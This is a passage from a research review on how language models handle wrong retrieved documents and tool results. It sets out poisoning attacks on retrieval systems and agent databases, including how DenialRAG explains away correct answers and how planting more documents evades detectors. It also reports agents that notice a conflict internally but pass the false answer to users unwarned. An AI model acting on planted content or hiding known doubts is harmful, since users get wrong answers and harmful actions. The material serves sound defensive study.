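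The method exaggerates whatever difference the context makes. Suppose a model that has read a wrong document gives a score of 3 to abstaining and 2 to the document's answer. Without the document, the scores are 3 and 0. If α is 1, the adjusted scores are 2 × 3 − 3 = 3 for abstaining and 2 × 2 − 0 = 4 for the document's answer, so the model gives the wrong answer when it would otherwise have abstained.

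The original method, CAD, used a fixed α of 1 on GRACE. AdaCAD sets α to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which lies between 0 and about 0.69. Pham Van and Tran looked at 267 cases where Llama knew the answer and the context was wrong.

| Method | Wrong | Abstained | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaCAD | 69.7% | 17.6% | 12.7% |
| CAD | 47.9% | 40.8% | 11.2% |
| Plain reader | 19.9% | 68.2% | 12.0% |

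Neither form of contrastive decoding recovered what the model knew, and both mostly replaced abstentions with wrong answers. When the context was correct, the same amplification of the context's influence made AdaCAD the best method tested with Llama, at 66.8 compared with 55.7 for the plain reader.

AdaCAD's α didn't indicate when the method should rely less on the context. On wrong contexts, α at the first word of the answer averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it wasn't. When Pham Van and Tran sorted the wrong contexts into thirds by α, AdaCAD's score fell from −38 in the lowest third to −79 in the highest, while the plain reader's score showed no clear trend.

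The size of the push can't be the whole explanation, though, because CAD gave fewer wrong answers than AdaCAD even though CAD's α is always larger. The trend across thirds also disappeared when the researchers averaged α over the whole response instead of using its first token. And the plain reader had a different prompt, which explicitly allowed it to abstain and told it not to follow either source blindly. That may explain some of the difference between 20% and 70%.

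### Notes, confidence and a prior

Pham Van and Tran's own system first shows the model the question and the context, and asks it to list related facts from memory instead of answering. Each of these notes confirms or contradicts a fact in the context, adds a new one or links the question to a possible answer. The system does this six times and counts how many runs produce each note, to measure how consistent the model is. In one example, all six runs gave Tinbergen as Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser. Only one gave Karl von Frisch as Tinbergen's adviser, and that note was false.

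A small network then estimates the probability that each note is true. It learned from about 24,000 notes, which the researchers labelled automatically using GRACE and the online database Wikidata. The system converts this probability into the confidence with which it will present the note:

odds of stated confidence = odds that the note is true × (value if true / cost if false)

The system gives a true note a value of 2 if it helps answer the question and 0.25 if it is peripheral, and gives a false note a value of −1. It multiplies the odds that a note is true by the value the note would have if true, then converts the result to a confidence level. A note with a 50% chance of being true has odds of 1, so the system presents it with 67% confidence if it is useful (odds of 2) and 20% if it is peripheral (odds of 0.25). It expresses this confidence in words, from "I am confident" to "I am not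 sure, but possibly".

The model next reads the question, the unedited context and the notes. It reports the context's answer, its own answer and whether the two conflict, then draws a conclusion. Keeping the context unedited matters because when the researchers deleted facts that the model rejected, the results were no better than when they deleted facts at random. The deletions often removed a link that the reader needed.

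Finally, a separate classifier estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. Only a quarter of the contexts in its training data were right, so the operator specifies the prior probability that a context is right in the actual deployment. The system then adjusts the classifier's estimates using the shortcut for changing priors. Moving the prior from 25% to 90% would raise a 20% estimate for the context's answer to about 87%. The system uses the usual threshold of 1/2 to decide whether to answer or abstain.

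With the prior set to 25%, Qwen scored 17.9 on wrong contexts, while the plain reader scored −63.9. On right contexts, Qwen scored 64.3, about 6 points below the plain reader. Its average over all four contexts was 45.3, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method.

The notes contributed most. Removing them lowered Qwen's average by 21.7 points, while presenting every note with full confidence lowered it by 7.1. When the context was wrong but Qwen knew the answer, the plain reader was right 8.2% of the time, compared with 67.0% with the notes. The knowledge was still available after Qwen was given the wrong context, but the plain reader rarely used it.

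The system also warned the user more often. When the context was wrong, Qwen gave a wrong answer without mentioning a conflict on 11.1% of questions, down from 69.2%. However, the system raised a false alarm on 12.7% of correct contexts and took about 5 seconds per question instead of less than a tenth of a second.

### Where the remedy gains nothing

When nearly every context is right, following it is the best policy, and the system only matches the best existing methods. It also can't help when the model has too little relevant knowledge. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's answers from memory were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 with a prior of 25% and 8.8 with a prior of 99%, while the plain reader scored 11.4.

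A model's memory can also be out of date. On questions about company owners, chief executives and similar facts, the system did 16.1 points worse than the plain reader when the context was right, because it sometimes chose an outdated answer. Running the model repeatedly also doesn't reveal a mistake it makes every time. In one case, all six runs wrongly named John Maynard Smith as Dawkins's adviser.

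Pham Van and Tran developed the system on GRACE, so they froze it before testing it on ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained an altered answer. With Qwen, it scored −22.5, far above the plain reader's −53.9 but level with Astute RAG. With Llama, it scored −29.1, while GenRead scored −9.5 by ignoring the documents and abstaining on 62% of questions. The errors in GRACE are often glaring, such as naming Vladimir Lenin as the author of *The Double Helix*. ClashEval includes much smaller errors, which may partly explain why the system did worse there.

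The system isn't reliable enough for decisions where errors must be rare. If an operator wants at most 5% of its answers on ClashEval to be wrong, Qwen could answer 93% of the questions when the documents are unaltered, but only 16% when one document in ten is altered.

### Who would set the prior?

Pham Van and Tran suggest a prior of 25% for unverified contexts, 50% for mostly reliable ones and at least 90% for curated ones. They leave estimating the prior from unlabelled questions to future work. A rough figure was good enough on GRACE, since any prior from 10% to 50% gave Qwen an average score between 43.4 and 45.3.

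A better estimate would most plausibly come from the company running the system, which can check a sample of retrieved answers by hand. If 90 out of 100 were right, the true share would probably be between 83% and 94%. The estimated odds that a retrieved answer is right could still be off by a factor of nearly two in either direction, which matters mainly when the two answers are close.

A single accuracy figure for the whole system would hide large differences between kinds of question. A company's manuals might be right about the dimensions of its products and wrong about half their prices. Given an average of 75%, the model would rely on the manuals too little for dimensions and too much for prices. The company would need a separate estimate for each kind of question, and would have to update it as the documents aged. Someone using a chatbot that searches the open web can't make these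 estimates, so the chatbot's provider would have to supply them.

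## Retrieved documents planted by an attacker

An attacker can write a document to make an agent answer one particular question with a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing, whereas a typo or an outdated page is wrong by accident.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) explain that a planted document works only if the search returns it for the target question and the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. These conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeated the question would rank high but contain no answer, while a persuasive article might never be retrieved. They therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition. Their attacker could not read the database or query the model.

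The attack produced the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time with five planted texts per question in a database of about 2.7 million. The other texts gave little protection because the model reads only the few passages the search returns. One planted text is often enough. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the attack with five texts per question and succeeded on 92 of 100 questions. In 91 of those 92 cases, at least one of the planted texts also worked on its own.

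### Explaining away the right answer

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) limits the attacker to one document of at most 100 words. Earlier attacks usually avoided mentioning the correct answer, since that might trigger the model's own knowledge of it. The DenialRAG document names the correct answer, gives a plausible reason why older sources reported it, and presents the wrong answer as the correction. For a question about how many episodes a television season had, the document might attribute the correct number to an old way of counting.

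This attack targets how a model decides between its memory and a document. A firm memory of a different answer is normally evidence against the document, but the denial explains why the model could have that memory even if the document were true.

In the earlier example with a context prior of 95%, the odds in a conflict were 0.19 to 0.04, or 4.75, in favour of the context over memory. Suppose the model gives the same answer every time it is asked without the document. If it does this on 90% of the questions it gets right from memory and 10% of those it gets wrong, the odds fall to 4.75 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.5, and memory is more likely to be right. But if the remembered answer were a widespread mistake, as the document claims, a model trained on the mistaken sources would also repeat it consistently, on perhaps 80% of such questions. The odds would then be 4.75 × 0.8/0.9, or about 4.2, and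 the document would be more likely to be right.

The experiments fit this idea, though language models may not reason this way. Averaged over four models and three sets of questions, the full document succeeded 75.3% of the time. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed the denial and kept the false claim, the success rate fell to 58.2%. With a denial that didn't name the correct answer, it was 66.5%.

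### Success by model and defence

The researchers then tested DenialRAG against four published defences. InstructRAG tells the model to read its passages sceptically. TrustRAG filters out passages that seem inconsistent with the others or with the model's knowledge. Astute RAG is the memory-first method from the GRACE tests. RobustRAG takes a kind of vote among the passages. The table gives the attack's success rate, averaged over the three sets of questions.

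| Model | No defence | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | Astute RAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 87% | 56% | 79% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 79% | 51% | 48% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 48% | 49% | 33% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% | 41% | 64% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 22% | 41% | 8% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52% | 23% | 26% | 51% | 7% |

Sceptical instructions helped the newer models much more than the two small open models, which benefited little. Astute RAG stopped nearly all successful attacks on GPT-5.2 but made almost no difference on DeepSeek. A fifth defence, which rewords the user's question before the search, lowered the attack's success rate by only 6 to 12 points.

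Without a defence, DenialRAG succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-4o and 40% on GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test. But GPT-5.5 gave the attacker's answer 79% of the time when the planted document presented the correct answer as out of date. That attack comes from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which also allows only one planted text per question. A model can check an alleged misconception against what it learned in training, but it can't check a claim about what has changed since then in the same way.

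### Counting a mention as a success

Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the response contained the wrong answer, even if it mentioned the planted claim only to reject it.

Dahal and Xiong measured how much this matters, using PoisonedRAG's texts and a small Llama model, with one planted text for each of 100 questions. Another language model judged that 35 responses endorsed the wrong answer without a defence, compared with 11 with TrustRAG. The judge was unsure about another 9 or 10 responses in each group, so the improvement is somewhat uncertain. Counting every response that contained the wrong answer, whether or not it endorsed it, showed no improvement, with 60 in each group.

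DenialRAG's success rates are therefore probably too high, especially under defences that lead a model to discuss the conflict. The ranking of the defences might change too.

One defence also looked worse under the judge. When Dahal and Xiong told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, its rate of endorsing the wrong answer rose from 35% to 61% on one set of questions and from 42% to 55% on another. They don't establish why.

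### Agents that query a corrupted database

An attack on a structured database meets both conditions more easily. The agents that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues studied request records that match a precise query, so a false record doesn't need a high ranking to be retrieved. The agents also have little to check the record against, because the database describes a company's private code, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

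In their main test, an agent had to find out whether a function was protected against SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into a user's input. The researchers supplied three false records, including one for a safety check that didn't exist in the code. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 30 times each. One run timed out, and in the other 269 the agent concluded that the function was protected. Six of those answers, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6, included caveats.

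When the researchers asked the models to analyse the function's security instead of asking a yes-or-no question, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models hedged more in these longer answers, so the lower figures don't show that they spotted the forgery.

Models also accepted better forgeries more often. The three models tested at every level of forgery quality never accepted records with suspicious names. They accepted records with plausible names but other visible mistakes 15% to 32% of the time, and records that followed the database's conventions every time. But when false records recommended obviously insecure code, models accepted them in at most 20% of trials. The models could recognise bad code from their general training, but could not tell whether a particular function existed.

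Whether a model accepted false records could also depend on how they arrived. GPT-5.1 always rejected them when they were in the user's message and always accepted them when they came from a tool.

### Asking for doubts

Telling the models to verify all tool responses independently, or to treat all outside data as potentially compromised, had no measurable effect. Their reasoning mentioned the instruction, but they still accepted the false records. In the main tests the database was their only tool, so they had no independent source to consult.

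A second source helped much more. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave three models a tool for searching the source code, and searches showed that the supposed safety check was missing. Acceptance fell from 100% to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to 25% for GPT-5-mini. Each model had only ten trials, and the contradiction was unusually clear.

The researchers also asked a follow-up question after the agent had answered. One version asked whether any of the evidence might be unreliable, without suggesting a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised doubts in every trial, whether the data was poisoned or clean. GPT-5-mini did so in 96.7% of trials for both kinds of data, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.3%. A warning that is equally likely for poisoned and clean data doesn't change the odds that the data is poisoned.

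Another version asked whether an attacker could have planted the specific false record. When the data had come through a tool, the three models then recognised the problem far more often, in 96.7% to 100% of trials. However, the researchers report no trials of that question on clean data, so the models might have agreed with any specific accusation.

Even a perfectly reliable answer would be of limited use, because a defender has to know which record to ask about. The question singled out a false record in a database of 42 million, and a defender who already suspected that record could check it directly against the code.

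An automated system could apply the question to every record behind an answer, but each additional record would raise the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an answer depends on five honest records and the model wrongly flags each one 10% of the time, independently. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If attackers had poisoned one answer in 10,000, nearly every alarm would be false. Naming a suspicion is more practical after an incident, when the operator knows what the attacker's records look like and can search for others.

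The most dependable fix that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found is to make the agents' connection to the database read-only, which doesn't rely on the model's judgement. An attacker then can't use that connection to add false records, but could still add them by other routes, such as corrupting the process that fills the database.

### A vote with a guarantee

RobustRAG, the voting defence in the DenialRAG tests, comes from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The model answers the question from each passage separately, and the answers are then combined. A planted passage can spoil the answer drawn from it, but it can't change how the model reads the other passages, so it gets only one vote, however persuasive its case against the correct answer is. The defence doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular document.

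Suppose the search returns eight passages. Seven produce the right answer and one produces the runner-up. Each passage an attacker replaces can move one vote from the right answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two.

| Passages replaced | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

The right answer is certain to win if its original lead is more than twice the number of replaced passages. Here the lead is six, so the right answer still wins after two replacements, but three can force a tie. The guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the defence.

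Votes are harder to count when the answers are free text, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count together. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. In the short-answer tests, if all ten passages produced an answer, a keyword had to appear in at least two answers to be kept, so a single planted passage couldn't introduce a new one. If only a few passages produced answers, the threshold was lower and a single planted passage could introduce a new keyword.

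Xiang and colleagues calculate a certified accuracy, the share of test questions that the system would answer correctly under every possible attack of a given size. With ten passages, one of them planted, a Mistral model using keywords had a certified accuracy of 38% on short questions about recent news. Its accuracy was 71% without an attack and 72% under the two attacks they tried. Those attacks were therefore far from the worst case the certificate allows for, though that worst case may be hard to achieve. On multiple-choice questions, where a simple vote works, the certified accuracy was 71%.

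The certificate is for testing a defence, because calculating it requires the honest passages and the correct answer. A system in use has neither, so it can't use the certificate to show that a particular answer is safe.

### What the vote assumes and what it costs

The guarantee holds only when few passages are planted. When an attacker controlled five of the ten passages, certified accuracy fell to zero. The model must also produce each answer separately, which RobustRAG ensures by showing it one passage at a time. But RobustRAG can't make the sources independent. If seven websites copied the same mistake, the mistake would get seven votes, and voting would keep correct passages from overriding it.

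Voting across retrieved documents also favors old information. When a company changes its chief executive, a search may return one new article and nine old ones. The vote tends to reject the new article for the same reason it tends to reject a planted document that falsely claims the facts have changed.

The method is also poorly suited to questions that need several passages. To find out which of two directors was born first, a model may need a separate passage for each birth date. The method can group passages, but that leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, and one planted passage can spoil its whole group's vote. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and voting on each, but leave this to future work.

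The DenialRAG results may partly reflect this weakness. Under RobustRAG, the attack succeeded on about 30% of questions from HotpotQA, a set designed to require several passages, compared with about 14% and 10% on the other two sets. But some of the higher HotpotQA rate may come from counting any mention of the attacker's answer as a success. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, 17 of 100 responses to HotpotQA questions contained the attacker's answer before anyone had planted a text.

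Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, criticise RobustRAG for losing information when it reduces answers to keywords. Their system also answers from each document separately, then uses a second model to find which answers contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of documents without a contradiction, preferring those that the search ranked higher, and gives the whole set to the first model, which can then combine facts from several documents.

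The proof covers attackers who control up to a fifth of the documents, and it depends on how well the second model detects contradictions. With eight honest documents, the proof holds only if that model wrongly reports a contradiction in fewer than about 6% of honest pairs. This limit gets stricter as the number of honest documents grows, but the guarantee is strong only when there are many documents.

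### Attackers who know the defence

Zhurekbay and colleagues assumed that their attacker didn't know which defence was running. Security researchers usually demand a harder test, with an adaptive attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. This doesn't always take much skill. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a defence with a layer that looked for suspicious patterns in the text, which an attacker could beat by leaving out a string it relied on. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes a more ambitious attack, in which the attacker trains a text generator to write false documents that still work after the system has reranked and paraphrased them.

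*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that passes each document through a separate language model, measures how the document changes that model's internal state, and removes documents whose effect is far from the majority's. In tests against three adaptive attacks, attack success stayed low even when the attacker knew the whole procedure.

The attacker in these tests couldn't query the separate model or use its internal values to improve the false documents. That restriction may not hold in practice. Quan and colleagues say the model can be any open-source one, so an attacker could download the likely candidates and test false documents on them. The paper's proof also assumes that false documents produce clearly different internal states from genuine ones, and such an attacker would try to prevent that difference.

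An attacker can get round many of these defences more simply by planting more documents. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that look for unusual patterns in the search scores of retrieved results. On HotpotQA, each detector caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one of the five results was planted, but both missed all 96 successful attacks when five texts were planted per question. With their adapted version of RobustRAG, endorsement of the wrong answer rose from 38% with one planted text to 71% with five, counting only the questions where the judge gave a clear verdict.

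Whether an attacker can get that many documents into the results depends on the search. Shen and colleagues argue that search engine developers have spent more than two decades making it hard to push several bad pages to the top. A company wiki that any employee can edit has no comparable protection. On an obscure subject, even a good search engine may find only two or three legitimate pages, so an attacker needs few documents to outnumber them.

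## Agents whose tools return wrong results

A tool can return a wrong result without any attacker, for instance when a program has a bug or a second model misreports a document. An agent can respond to a doubtful result in more ways than a model that only reads documents. It can search again in different words, run different code, or work out the answer itself. But a wrong result can also do more harm, because the agent may act on it.

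Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 language models with wrong tool results. They changed only the part of a tool's correct output that the answer depended on, then gave the agent the altered version.

### Three tools and how they went wrong

In the web search test, the agents answered 418 factual questions. They wrote their own queries, and each search returned up to five results that another model had rewritten to include a false answer. Some false answers were plausible, such as Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, when the question was who is chancellor of Germany. Yang and colleagues also tried answers taken from unrelated questions, such as "11", and invented ones, such as "Teslan Fengrave".

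The agents had to summarise three named papers or novels. They could call a sub-agent, a second language model that read each document, but they saw only its five-sentence reports. The plausible error replaced a main claim with a false one. For example, one report said that the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, uses convolution instead of attention. Another version kept every true claim and added a false one.

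For arithmetic, the agents ran code to solve 300 problems, and the researchers altered every number that the code printed:

reported value = s × true value × r, or s × true value ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100

The value p, which sets the size of the error, is between 1 and 100 for plausible errors and between 101 and 10,000 for large ones. The value s is 1 or −1, so half of the problems also get the wrong sign. If the true value is 200 and p is 20, the tool reports 240, 166.667, or the negative of either.

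The distortion stays the same for each problem, so an agent that repeats its calculation gets the same wrong answer. But it could expose the fault by printing a number it already knows. With r at 1.2, code that should print 10 would print 12.

### How often agents adopt the error

The adoption rate is how often the agent's final answer contains the false content, counting only runs in which the tool returned it. A high rate isn't always a fault, because an agent that doesn't know the answer has good reason to rely on its tool. The override rate is more informative because it measures adoption only on questions that the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

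| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption, plausible error | Override, plausible error | Adoption, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated), 36.9% (invented) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (added claim) |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (large error) |

In search, agents adopted invented answers about three times as often as unrelated ones. The invented answer "Teslan Fengrave" looks like a chancellor's name, unlike the unrelated answer "11". The agents seem to check whether an answer is the right kind more reliably than whether it is true.

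The code results are the clearest sign of over-reliance, because the models could solve most of the problems without the tool. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% on their own, yet adopted the tool's error on 49% to 60% of those. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted the error on only 7.1% of the problems it could solve and Muse Glimmer on 4.7%, so this isn't inevitable. But Muse Glimmer's rate in search was 59.1%, so resisting one tool's errors doesn't guarantee resisting another's.

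Agents caught more of the errors that were easy to check. Across all 14 models, agents adopted plausible code errors 13% of the time in addition and 57% of the time in logarithms. The rate was 56% when the wrong number had the right sign and 15% when it had the wrong sign. A model can easily tell that a sum should be positive, but it has to do more work to find that a logarithm is 8% too high.

Altered search results often overrode models' answers, even on questions the models could reliably answer on their own. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered results. On facts that never change, the override rate was still 54%.

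Wrong results also misled agents in longer tasks. When agents used a sub-agent's report to answer multiple-choice questions about a long text, they adopted the report's false claim 94.7% of the time, and the override rate was 91.9%. The override rate probably overstates how much knowledge the report displaced, because the questions had four options and guessing would produce at least two correct answers in three attempts about 16% of the time. In tasks that needed both a looked-up fact and a calculation, average accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26% when both tools were wrong.

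Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller, 90-question search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption rates were between 49% and 59%. The override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions the models had just answered correctly without searching, was between 33% and 40%. The test is too small to rank the four models. For example, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is 14% to 55%.

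Errors that researchers write to be plausible may mislead agents more than errors that tools make on their own. *ToolGate* (2026) examined ordinary tool calls by an agent that answers questions about images. When the agent already had the right answer and the tool's output was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). But the agent could also look at the image, which is a better check than most agents have on a search result.

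### The same number from a tool and from a user

Yang and colleagues then gave six of the models the same false content in three ways: as a tool result, as something the user had found, and as background text under a heading. The table gives the adoption rates.

| Content | From the tool | From the user | As background text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent reports | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
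| Code results | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Whether the tool or the user supplied the result mattered little for search results and reports, but it mattered a great deal for code results. With code results, GPT-5.4-mini adopted the wrong number in 48.8% of cases when it came from the tool and in none when it came from the user.

The most likely reason is that a model still does the sum itself when a user gives it a number, but when it has a code tool, it leaves the sum to the tool and has no answer of its own to compare with the result. With a search result, the model often can't work out the answer itself, so it matters less whether the answer came from a user or a tool.

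The prompts may also have contributed, because the code prompt included an instruction to solve the problem with the tool, while the search prompt only described the tool. And an agent with the code tool could run several calculations, all distorted by the same factor and so consistent with one another, while the user supplied just one number. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't prove that models trust a tool more than a person, but it does show that a test with false text in the prompt can badly underestimate how readily a model will accept wrong results from a tool. Likewise, the GPT-5.1 agent rejected false database records from a user but accepted them from a tool.

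### Agents that notice the error and pass it on

An agent that adopts a false result may still have noticed the problem. Nearly every model made more tool calls when its code results were wrong than when they were right, which suggests that something prompted it to check.

Two Qwen models expose their full reasoning, which provides more direct evidence. When the smaller model adopted a wrong code result and gave it to the user, its final reasoning mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time and included the correct value 73.0% of the time. For the larger model, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. The presence of the correct value is stronger evidence than the mention of a conflict, because the conflict count includes remarks about rounding and formatting.

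Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the search and code answers that contained the false content included a warning to the user. Muse Glimmer wrote two thirds of those warnings, and the rate for the other 13 models was 1.5%. The required answer format, which ended with a short final line, didn't prevent a warning, because Muse Glimmer gave one in about half of its search answers that adopted the error.

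Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of the error inside three models. They recorded each model's internal values just after it received its first code result, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on those values to separate true results from false ones. They used only runs in which the model later accepted the result. Given one true and one false result, the probe ranked them correctly between 99.3% and 100% of the time.

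So the information needed to tell true from false was present in the model even when its answer was wrong. That doesn't mean the model was using it, or that it amounted to a suspicion. The probe learned from labelled examples, which the model didn't have, and could have picked up surface features, such as extra decimal places left by the multiplication. It also covers only code results, where the model has the problem and can roughly estimate the answer. A probe for false search results could be much harder to build.

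### Notices that models disbelieve and obey

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between judgement and action. They wrote 196 false notices, such as a demand for payment or a change of meeting place, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organisation. A model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked the model to do what the notice required, and the model had simulated tools for payments, messages, web forms and calendars.

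Gemini 3.6 Flash still acted on 27% of the false notices it had rated 3 or lower. Three open models acted on 63% to 73% of theirs, and Qwen3-14B acted on 99%.

The user's request explains much of this. The models acted on 67% of the notices they distrusted when users asked for the action directly, but only 27% when users forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately. A model might reasonably conclude that a user who asks for a payment has already decided to make it. Kanaan and colleagues also counted actions with and without a warning together, although obeying is more defensible with a warning.

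Whether an agent acted on a false notice depended more on the kind of harm involved than on how credible the agent rated the notice. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every false request for money or passwords, but acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules, places and procedures, even though it rated their credibility at only 1.7 on average. When the researchers added obvious signs of a scam to a set of notices, average credibility fell by almost one point, but the rate of harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points.

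Harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average when the models were not asked for a rating first. A developer could use the rating step as a simple safeguard, but a test that includes it will make the model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

A short warning about misinformation reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but correct actions on legitimate notices also fell, from 89% to 48%. If a harmful action is as bad as failing to act on a legitimate notice, the warning does more good than harm for this model only when more than about two thirds of notices are false. If a harmful action is ten times as bad, that threshold falls to about one in six.

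### Three prompts and a label

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions that a developer could add to an agent's prompt: compare the tool's result with what the agent already knows ("Compare"), run one different check if the two conflict ("Verify"), and report the conflict to the user and explain which claim the agent used ("Disclose"). The table gives six-model averages for accuracy when the tool is right and for adoption of plausible errors when it is wrong.

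| Tool and measure | No added instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

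"Verify" has the best balance, because it lowers adoption with every tool and does almost no harm when the tool is right. But its 70% adoption rate for search is still very high. These figures are averages, and the effect varies widely between models. "Verify" cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of wrong code results from 60.4% to 31.3% but had no effect on Gemma 4 31B.

In search, almost all the accuracy lost with the "Compare" prompt came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5% when results were correct. The other five models hardly changed. When search was corrupted, Qwen3-30B also received the false answer on only 204 questions with this prompt, down from about 378 per run, probably because it searched less and answered more often from memory. The prompt seems to have mainly discouraged this model from searching, rather than helped it judge the results.

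A tool's provider could instead label each result. When agents were told to consider the label, marking false search results as low in reliability reduced their adoption rate from 75.4% to 70.3%, while marking them as high in reliability left it at 74.9%. Naming a source had a similarly small effect. Agents adopted 72.2% of the false results attributed to Reuters and 71.1% of those attributed to the social network X. Without the instruction to consider labels, none had a reliable effect.

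These labels are a crude form of the context prior, and the models barely used them. Yang and colleagues put them only on false results, so we don't know how much harm it does to mark a true result as unreliable. A provider that could label results accurately could also leave out the bad ones.

### Steering the model toward suspicion

Since the probes could separate true results from false ones, Yang and colleagues tried using the same kind of difference to change the models' behaviour. They averaged a model's internal values after false code results, subtracted the average after true ones, and added a multiple of this difference to the model's internal values while it worked. This method, called activation steering, pushes the model toward its state after a false result. They tested it on 100 new problems.

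| Model | Steering strength | Adopted the false result | Correct despite the false result | Correct with a true result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| | 0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| | 1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 46% | 28% | 100% |
| | 0.25 | 42% | 29% | 99% |
| | 1 | 31% | 27% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 28% | 17% | 100% |
| | 0.25 | 25% | 7% | 99% |
| | 1 | 23% | 10% | 24% |

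A gentle push helped Qwen3-30B a little. A strong push nearly stopped it from adopting false tool results but severely damaged its performance. When given false results, it gave no usable answer to 38 problems and a wrong answer different from the tool's to 57. The adoption rate doesn't count these failures, so on that measure alone the strong push would look successful.

Gemma has the same problem when steered at low strength. It adopted slightly fewer errors, but its accuracy when given false results fell by 10 points. Steering can make a model reject a number without helping it find the right one. The walking robot that had never practised blind had the same difficulty. Yang and colleagues also gained little from trying to train models to resist false results.

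### Loud and silent failures

Broken tools often return an error message, but some faults produce none. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the two kinds of fault by testing six models on 24 tasks in simulated systems for trading, travel booking, file management and similar jobs. In most of the 1,920 trials, one tool call went wrong and later calls worked normally.

In three of the faults, the tool visibly failed. It timed out, disappeared, or rejected the call as if someone had renamed one of its settings. The silent fault returned a wrong value in the usual format without an error, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list with an item missing. Another language model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

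| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| Loud fault | 91.3% |
| Silent fault | 58.8% |
| No fault | 26.8% |

The figures for the three loud faults were within a point of one another, although each fault required a different response. The agents seem to react more to error messages than to the content of results.

An agent is only about 2.2 times as likely to complain after a silent fault as after a correct result (58.8/26.8). If one result in a hundred is silently wrong, a complaint raises the probability that a given result is wrong from 1% to about 2%.

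Silent faults did little damage to the final state of the simulated systems. Kraishan compared each trial with a fault-free run of the same model and task. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because the models don't act the same way every time. Trials with a silent fault matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, which is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. But this measure only covers changes to the system, so it misses errors such as an agent reading a wrong account balance and reporting it to the user.

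Kraishan also added a line to the prompt asking one pair of models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. Detection of silent faults barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. Yang and colleagues' "Verify" prompt may have worked better because it named a specific thing to do, such as deriving the result in a different way. The two studies also used different measures, and Kraishan's would count an agent that avoided a false result without commenting on it as having failed to notice.

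### When a tool is worse than none
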